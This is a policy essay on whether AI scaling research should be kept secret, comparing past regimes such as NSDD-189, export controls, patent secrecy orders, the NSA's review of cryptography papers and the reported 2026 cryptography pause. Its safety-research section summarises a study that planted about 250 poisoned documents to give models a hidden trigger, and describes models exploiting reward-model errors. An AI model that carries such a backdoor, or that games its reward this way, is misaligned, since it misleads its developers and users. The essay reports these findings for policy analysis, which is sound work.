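Gross reports that the officials who met in August 1945 to end the wartime secrecy orders worried that keeping such a system in peacetime would drive invention underground and slow progress. By the end of the year fewer than 800 orders remained, most of them on nuclear energy. Nuclear physicists then came under the Atomic Energy Act, which defined secret data so broadly that they often had to guess what it covered.

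In 1950, *Scientific American* was already printing Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb when the Atomic Energy Commission demanded cuts. The magazine's publisher, Gerard Piel, said that the disputed passages repeated published information, but the magazine made the cuts, and officials burned 3,000 copies. Bethe knew better than almost anyone what the real secrets were. A young physicist without a clearance would have had much less basis for judging what was safe to publish, so the safest choice would have been to write about something else.

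Scientists and officials proposed two main remedies. One was to take basic science out of the secret category, as the first draft of Senator McMahon's bill would have done. The other was to give reviewers a detailed list of subjects. In 1946 a committee under the physicist Richard Tolman recommended releasing much of the wartime science and sorted subjects by how soon the government could publish them. The committee doubted that concealing scientific information could help national security in the long run. Its work led to guides that reviewers used to clear documents one at a time. The guides sped up the release of old papers but were less help to scientists choosing a new research topic, who wanted to know before starting whether they could publish the results.

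### The Corson report and NSDD-189

The same dispute returned in the early 1980s over Soviet efforts to obtain American technology. Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, recalls that a January 1982 speech by Admiral Bobby Inman, the deputy director of the CIA, set off a wide discussion of how to reconcile science with security. Corson chaired a panel on the question. Its report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), accepted that the Soviet Union had gained militarily from American technology. But in the damaging cases that officials showed the panel, none of the losses came directly from open scientific communication. Equipment sales, spying and illegal trade had done more harm.

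The panel preferred strict secrecy for a few specific things to loose control over "wide areas of science". It recommended no restriction on university research unless the technology met four conditions together:

1. It is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production methods.
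3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source, or any friendly country that is also a source protects it equally well.

For the few unclassified projects that met all four criteria, the National Academies panel suggested that the research contract could give an agency 60 days to comment on a manuscript, but no power to order changes. The panel also wanted the government to cut its list of militarily critical technologies, then about 700 pages long, to those that were truly critical.

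The panel was most concerned about practical know-how, which it compared to a recipe. A visitor learns this by working in a laboratory for months, and seldom from a published paper. In AI, the obvious counterpart is the training recipe. It is as hard to say whether a scaling law counts as know-how as it was to say whether it counts as a result or a technique under McMahon's distinction.

President Reagan adopted much of this approach in September 1985. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency must classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the money. Unlike Bethe, a scientist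 therefore learns the rules at the start.

The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. Under this definition, the work in the University case counts as fundamental research, but the work in the Laboratory case does not. The directive's legal force is limited, however. It covers federally funded work, and the academic in the University case has no government money. It also makes an exception for restrictions in statutes, so Congress could override it with an AI secrecy act.

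Later advisers have mostly endorsed the directive. The government reaffirmed it in 2001 and 2010, according to COGR, an association of research universities. FAS reports that JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, concluded in 2019 that going further was "neither feasible nor desirable". In 2024 JASON again advised against broad controls on sensitive fields and proposed reviewing risks project by project (Taylor 2024, *JASON Urges Caution in Adding New Research Security Controls*). The National Academies' *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022) questioned even the narrow approach, partly because most modern technology now depends on platforms shared worldwide.

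### Is scaling research a narrow area?

The panel wrote its conditions with universities and the Soviet Union in mind, but they can also be applied to the three test cases and to any military rival.

| Condition | University case | Laboratory case | Loss-trend case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid development and quick application | Met | Met | Met |
| Direct military use, or mixed use with production methods | Partly met, since the law helps plan training | Met | Not met, since the chart contains no method |
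| Significant near-term military advantage | Not met | Possibly met for a new developer with many chips | Not met |
| No less careful source abroad | Not met | Met only for this company's own constants | Met for this company's losses until it publishes them |

No case clearly meets all four conditions. The Laboratory case comes closest, but saving a few weeks in training a general-purpose model falls far short of a significant military advantage. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek also fit their own scaling laws.

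Scaling research as a whole is also too widespread to restrict, since researchers in many areas routinely fit such curves. The constants fitted to one company's largest runs are narrow enough to restrict, and the panel thought that specific secrets of this kind should be "classified strictly and guarded carefully".

One of the panel's arguments for openness has weakened since 1982. The panel called its strategy "security by accomplishment". It accepted that rivals would read American papers, because American industry could turn new science into products faster than Soviet industry could. The leading Chinese AI companies are only months behind American ones and apply new methods quickly, so the case for openness in AI has to rest more on how little a forecast reveals.

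### How far AI research has closed without a law

AI companies have already stopped publishing much of what they once shared. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose how much compute it used for GPT-4 and o1. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, which had published the 2022 scaling law, was delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months and requiring its researchers to persuade more colleagues before they could publish.

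The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their compute and how people use their models. The 2025 edition changed some questions and added new companies, so the fall partly reflects a change in what the index measures. That edition also predates the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026.

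University groups can still do a lot. With 64 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a group can perform about 6.6 × 10^22 operations in a month, more than enough to fit a scaling law to small models. It can also test models whose weights are public, as Ivanov did. EleutherAI, a nonprofit, has released Pythia, a family of 16 small models with 154 saved stages of training for each, so researchers can watch abilities develop.

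Other work needs more computing than a group with 64 chips has. Those chips would take almost nine months to supply the 400,000 GPU-hours that Khatri and colleagues used for their scaling law for reinforcement learning, even if they were as fast as the chips in that study. A month of computing on the 64 chips is about 1,500 times smaller than a run of 10^26 operations, so the group cannot check its own curve at that scale.

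### Safety research that needs scaling data

Secrecy about scaling studies matters most for safety research, because a safety method that works on small models may fail on large ones. A scaling study can show whether the method works better or worse as models grow, before anyone builds the larger model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI did this in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a language model to please a reward model, a second model that imitates human judgements. If the training goes on too long, the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and its answers get worse while their scores keep rising. The team used a large reward model to stand in for true human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. For reinforcement learning, true quality followed this curve:

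R = d(α − β ln d)

Here d measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. Quality rises at first, peaks where d = e^(α/β − 1), and then falls. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so a developer could estimate how far to train against a larger reward model before quality fell. To tell whether a current model had passed its peak, an outsider would need the same kind of data from the company that trained it.

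Research on sabotaging models through their training data has a similar limit. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted malicious documents in the training text of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to give every model a hidden trigger that made it produce gibberish, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. If that number stays constant as models grow, attacks on large models are much easier than people had assumed. But the largest run took about 2 × 10^22 operations, some 5,000 times fewer than 10^26, and the team could not say whether the pattern continues in larger models.

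Researchers who study whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one need to know how quickly the gap between the two will grow. This work depends on losses, test scores and compute figures from large runs. Little of it requires the exact training recipe, so a company could release much of the useful data without revealing the recipe, which is what a rival wants most.

### How much would a law add?

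A supporter of controls can reply that companies' own secrecy already does most of this harm. An academic who wants a leading company's constants cannot get them today, and would be no worse off if the law also forbade their release. This reply is largely right for the Laboratory case, because a law limited to constants that a company has never published would take little from science at first.

Commercial secrets get out in time. Researchers change jobs, six-month embargoes end, and companies may publish old methods once they have moved on to new ones. Official secrets tend to last longer. Gross found that during the war, four agencies had to agree before the Patent Office lifted a secrecy order, and officials preferred to leave orders in place to be safe. Officials have a reason to be cautious, because they may lose their careers for releasing a dangerous fact but don't get blamed for discoveries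 that secrecy prevented.

The reply fails if the law also covers universities and open developers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that companies already withhold four out of every five useful scaling results. A law that made the fifth secret too would increase the number of secret results by only a quarter, but people outside the companies would lose access to all the results they can still read. These people include the groups that corrected DeepMind's formula, extended it to scarce data and published a scaling law for reinforcement learning. The leading companies would still have their own results and might gain from the law, since Gross notes that secrecy can protect established firms by holding back new competitors.

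Even a narrow law could discourage open work if its limits were unclear. When a nonprofit publishes the weights, data and training logs for a family of models, anyone can use the logs to fit a scaling law. The nonprofit's staff would have to ask a lawyer before each release whether the model was large enough to be covered, and some would decide to publish less.

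## Controls weaker than classification

A government can try to slow the spread of a technique without classifying it. It can require a licence to share it with foreigners, put a secrecy order on a patent application, let companies sue over stolen know-how, or ask researchers to withhold it. Governments have used all of these measures for decades, mostly in fields where the danger was clearer than it is in AI forecasting.

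### Export controls

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists goods, software and technology that need a licence for certain countries or uses. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that the law treats such a release as an export to the person's country of nationality, but exempts permanent residents and certain protected individuals. *§ 734.15*, reprinted by CustomsMobile, defines releases to include oral and written exchanges, as well as letting someone inspect an item that reveals the technology.

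Scaling laws are not on the list. If BIS added them, an engineer in the Laboratory case might need a licence before telling a Chinese colleague the constants over lunch. The company would have to apply for licences or keep some foreign staff out of planning.

These rules do not cover published work. BIS's *§734.8* exempts technology that comes out of fundamental research if the researcher intends to publish it, an idea also found in NSDD-189. Under BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, intending to publish is enough, even if no journal accepts the paper. The FAQs name one exception, for encryption code, which is left over from the rules that Bernstein and Junger challenged in court.

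The exemption would treat two identical formulas differently. The academic in the University case intends to publish and needs no licence, whereas the company intends to keep its formula private and would need one to share it with a foreign rival. But the company could avoid the control by posting the formula online, where every foreign rival could read it.

The academic could also lose the exemption by cooperating with the government. In *fundamental research exclusion exemption*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its researchers that the exemption applies only if they have not accepted publication approval by a sponsor or the government, or citizenship limits on who can join the team. A review scheme that gave an agency a veto over scaling papers might therefore bring those papers under export control, even if the researchers had volunteered for review.

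In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of AI models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the larger rule that contained this control, and told staff not to enforce it. The control on weights was never tested in practice, and most of the opposition to the larger rule concerned its limits on chip sales to friendly countries.

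It might have aged badly, since most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models would have fallen below the threshold.

China runs a comparable system. Its commerce and science ministries publish a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. An exporter of restricted technology needs official consent before starting serious negotiations and a licence once it has a contract. In August 2020 the ministries added several AI techniques, including personalised recommendation based on data analysis. President Trump was then pressing ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business, and the new entry gave Beijing a say in whether the sale could include the recommendation algorithm. The catalogue worked well as a bargaining tool because the sale was a large, visible transaction that needed both governments' approval, whereas someone can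 pass on a few constants without a contract or an approval.

### Patents and trade secrets

Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An applicant who disobeys risks two years in prison. The applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation.

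A secrecy order lasts a year, but the agency that wanted it can renew it as often as it likes, so the expiry date does little to limit the secrecy. The number of orders in force passed 6,000 in 2022. Agencies have added fewer than 200 a year over roughly the past two decades, or at most 4,000 in total, so at least a third of the orders must be more than about two decades old.

Patent secrecy orders would restrict hardly any scaling forecasts. Patents do not cover bare mathematical formulas, and a company that wants to hide a training method has no reason to describe it in a patent application.

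Trade-secret law fits the Laboratory case much better. It protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue a thief, and federal prosecutors can bring charges that carry up to ten years in prison per count, or fifteen if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had spent about a year copying thousands of pages to a personal account while working with two technology companies in China. The pages were about the chips and software Google uses to train AI models, and Google did not find out about the copying until late 2023. An engineer who memorised the constants of a scaling law would leave no record of copying,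 so prosecutors would find it much harder to prove the theft.

Trade-secret law does not restrict anyone who finds the same information independently or works it out from a product, so it does not stop an academic or a competitor from fitting their own forecasting formula. It is also weak against publishers. In 1999 Ford had evidence that a website's owner had broken Michigan's trade-secret law, but a federal judge there refused to stop the site from posting Ford's internal documents because the order would have been a prior restraint.

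Trade-secret law cannot make a company keep its own secret. A developer may sell its scaling law to a foreign partner, and only an export control or a new statute would stop the sale.

### The NSA and the cryptographers, 1977–1981

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the American government, has asked researchers to withhold their work before. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the IEEE, a society of engineers, that authors who presented cryptography papers at an upcoming symposium might violate the export rules for weapons. The agency said Meyer had acted alone. Martin Hellman of Stanford had recently helped invent public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. On a lawyer's advice, he presented two of his students' papers himself so that the students would not bear the risk, and the government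 prosecuted nobody.

The following year the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, put secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and other private inventors hoped to sell. Davida's university protested, newspapers took up both cases, and the government lifted the orders within months.

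Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, wanted some legal authority over private cryptography papers but did not get it. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a study group that included the NSA's general counsel, and in February 1981 the group proposed a voluntary trial. Authors would send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes. If an author and the agency disagreed, a committee of five, most of them appointed from outside the agency, would give its opinion, but the author could still publish the paper unchanged. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought any such restraint would damage the research without protecting the country.

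Some authors did send in their papers, and the NSA reportedly objected to very few. The agency saw the research early, with little burden on the authors. But the scheme could not stop a determined publisher. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students for whom Hellman had spoken in 1977. Copies were already circulating, and the programmer John Gilmore posted one online.

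Cryptography was a small field in 1981, and the NSA employed more experts in it than anyone else. Neither is true of scaling research. Reviewers would receive papers from all over machine learning, few of them dangerous. The people best able to judge the important ones would work for the companies whose lead over competitors depended on the reviewers' decisions.

### Bird flu papers and MIRI's silence

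Biologists faced a harder version of the same problem in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December, the American government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the mutations and methods that would let someone repeat the experiments.

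The board had no power to order this. The journals were willing to consider it if the government could send the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, for example to recognise the mutations in wild birds. The government could not set up such a system in time. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization concluded that the papers should eventually appear in full. The following month the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously for publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's. Both teams published in full by the end of June.

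The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one within days. A court agreed in 2013 that he had needed the licence. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling the question, so it is still uncertain whether European export rules apply to scientific manuscripts.

Redaction failed here because, although the advisers could identify the dangerous details, nobody had decided who else should receive them or how. Anyone writing a rule to remove the constants from scaling papers would need to settle both questions before the first paper arrived.

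In November 2018 MIRI, the nonprofit whose draft treaty would ban some AI research, announced that it would keep most of its new results secret unless someone made a case for publishing them. Its director, Nate Soares, feared that insights into making AI safe might also make it more capable, and wanted researchers to be able to follow an idea without first working out whether it should be made public. Two years later MIRI reported that its main line of secret research had made too little progress and that it was changing its strategy. Outsiders can't tell whether secrecy slowed the work or whether any of it was dangerous. The policy did the public little harm, because it covered one small organisation whose staff had agreed to it.

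### The cryptography pause of 2026

In December 2026 the NSA was again at the centre of a dispute over private cryptography research, this time at AI companies. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies said on the record that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*). The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately urged the operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

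Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and strengthened the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries, and it does not mention a pause in research.

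Reports of the pause rely on anonymous sources. Constantin (2026) writes in *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* that The Information first reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from encryption-breaking mathematics. *The New York Times* then reported that the NSA had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to stop such work. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that at least three companies had told officials they could plausibly break encryption if they used enough compute, though they had not done so. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work. According to VandeHei, it was unclear whether all of them complied.

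Reuters went further the same day. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries its report, which relies on two unnamed people. They said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request, Google in November and, according to one of them, Anthropic in October. They also described three rules the agency was considering:

- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work
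- limits on how far commercial users can use AI to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms
- a first look for the NSA at any significant code-breaking result

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

On 8 December the NSA said that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies. The passages quoted in The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (2026) leave open whether it had asked for a pause specifically in cryptography. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to confirming the request when he told a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and who sees it and when.

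A request to pause is therefore likely, but its scope is uncertain. Anthropic published research on another branch of cryptography on 30 November, so a pause since October either did not cover that branch or began after the work was finished. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), a critical essay on the security researcher Christopher Soghoian's website, says Reuters reported that the NSA had "shut down" the companies' research. But Reuters reported a request, and nobody has identified a legal order behind it.

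*The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that limits on finding flaws would leave consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed. Castro also questions whether the NSA should be trusted with the role. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys government agencies would have held. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in it. Documents leaked in 2013 revealed that the NSA had secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys to weaken it, and the standards agency NIST later withdrew the algorithm.

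Soghoian objected on other grounds, telling Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the Reuters sources put the delay to Anthropic at nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. The other said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work because it had been classified. VandeHei, by contrast, called the government's handling of the matter smart and proactive.

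### Why a broken code is not a forecast

The case for holding back a code-breaking result is much stronger than for a scaling forecast. An attack on a common encryption method works against systems already in use, so someone who learns it and has enough computing power can begin reading messages or forging signatures. A scaling law can cause harm only after someone has used it to build a model and then misused that model.

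Delay also gives operators time to replace a weak encryption method. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027. Keeping the attack secret would be most useful until most other operators had done the same, so the secrecy could eventually end. It can't protect everything, because an adversary can store recorded messages and decrypt them later. Governments could prepare while a scaling forecast stayed secret, but they would first need to see it, and there is no equivalent fix after which it would be safe to publish.

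With both kinds of information, a warning to defenders can also help attackers. The official announcements named no broken algorithm, but *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* describes how the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda studied which methods the NSA's guidance flagged and inferred that the hidden discovery might be a way to attack a widely used family of codes without a quantum computer. Whether or not he is right, the government's warning had told attackers roughly where to look.

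According to the Axios report, the companies told officials that they could plausibly break encryption with enough compute. A rival would learn more from this forecast than from a curve of pretraining loss, because it names a target and suggests that a large effort would succeed. If a company fitted a scaling law to its models' success at breaking codes and used it to estimate the compute needed to break a particular cipher, the reasons for guarding details of the attack would partly apply to the scaling law.

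### The options side by side

The table sets out how these controls work. The last row relies on the Reuters report.

| Control | Who decides | Who is bound | Appeal | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export control | Commerce Department | Anyone who holds listed technology and has not published it | To a senior Commerce official, with little review by courts | None for the rule, usually four years for a licence |
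| Invention secrecy order | A defence agency, through the Patent Office | The patent applicant and others who know of the order | To the Secretary of Commerce | One year, renewable without limit |
| Trade-secret law | The owner, then a court | Employees, partners and anyone who knowingly takes or receives the secret improperly | Ordinary courts | When the secret becomes public |
| Cryptography review of 1981 | The author, after hearing from the NSA | Nobody | To an advisory committee | Two-year trial |
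| H5N1 review | Authors and journals, on a board's advice | Nobody formally | None, but the board reconsidered | Ended after about three months |
| MIRI's policy | MIRI | Its own staff | Internal only | None set |
| NSA proposals of 2026 | Unknown | AI company staff, and perhaps users | Unknown | Unknown |

The legally binding controls either have no end date or can run indefinitely. The voluntary ones ended sooner, because authors lost patience or advisers changed their minds. A scaling law describes a training recipe that its owner will soon replace, so a binding control on it would need an expiry date that no single official can extend.

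### Delay, confidential disclosure and redaction

Without a secrecy statute, an author could still delay publishing a forecast, show it only to a regulator, or publish it without the constants and compute figures.

Delaying publication works best in the Laboratory case. Ho and colleagues estimated that methods become six times as efficient each year, or about 2.4 times in six months. A company that published its scaling law a year late would mostly be describing methods it had already replaced, and scientists would still get the data. Delay achieves little in the University case, because any developer able to use the formula can fit another within weeks.

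In the Loss-trend case, delaying publication would defeat the purpose of warning the public. At its 2026 rate of decline, OpenAI's loss would reach the range where Pachocki expects "transformative capabilities" in about five months. If OpenAI had held the chart back for half a year, the public might have received the warning at about the time those capabilities arrived.

Disclosure to a regulator also works best for the Laboratory case. Under the June 2026 order, the government can see certain models up to 30 days before other partners do. A forecast could reach officials before training starts, perhaps months earlier, when they can still prepare tests or object. The company would have to trust the agency to keep a few numbers safe, so the choice of agency matters. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and an agency that runs its own AI projects might be tempted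 to use the forecast.

The company could prove to everyone else that it had made an honest forecast without revealing it. Before training, it would publish a hash of the document, a short string that a program calculates from the text and that changes completely if anyone alters it. After training, it would give the document to an auditor, or to the public once the recipe was obsolete, who could check it against the hash. The company would have to add random characters to the document before hashing it, because otherwise a rival could calculate the hash for every plausible loss until one matched.

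Confidential disclosure makes little sense for the academic, because a regulator can read the published paper. Disclosing a loss trend confidentially would hide it from the competitors and independent analysts who found most of the problems with OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures.

A company in the Laboratory case could show that its forecasts work by publishing them without constants or compute, roughly as OpenAI did for GPT-4. It would also have to leave out the chart, because readers can recover most of a formula from plotted points. It might report only the size of the error, but a small percentage of the total loss can be a large share of the loss that better training could still remove. By the corrected 2022 formula, a model trained with 10^26 operations has a loss of about 1.88, of which only 0.06 lies above the floor. A forecast "within 1 per cent" could be off by 0.019, nearly a third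 of that 0.06.

Redaction would do the University case more harm than good. Other researchers could refit the formula from the description of the method, but they would find it harder to notice a mistake like the one in DeepMind's constants. The loss trend already leaves out compute, and a company could also rescale the losses so that the first model scores 100 and the latest scores 0. Analysts could still see that progress had become about seven times as fast, since rescaling does not change the ratio between two slopes. But they could no longer calculate when the loss would reach 0.70, and nobody could use the figures to set a common limit.
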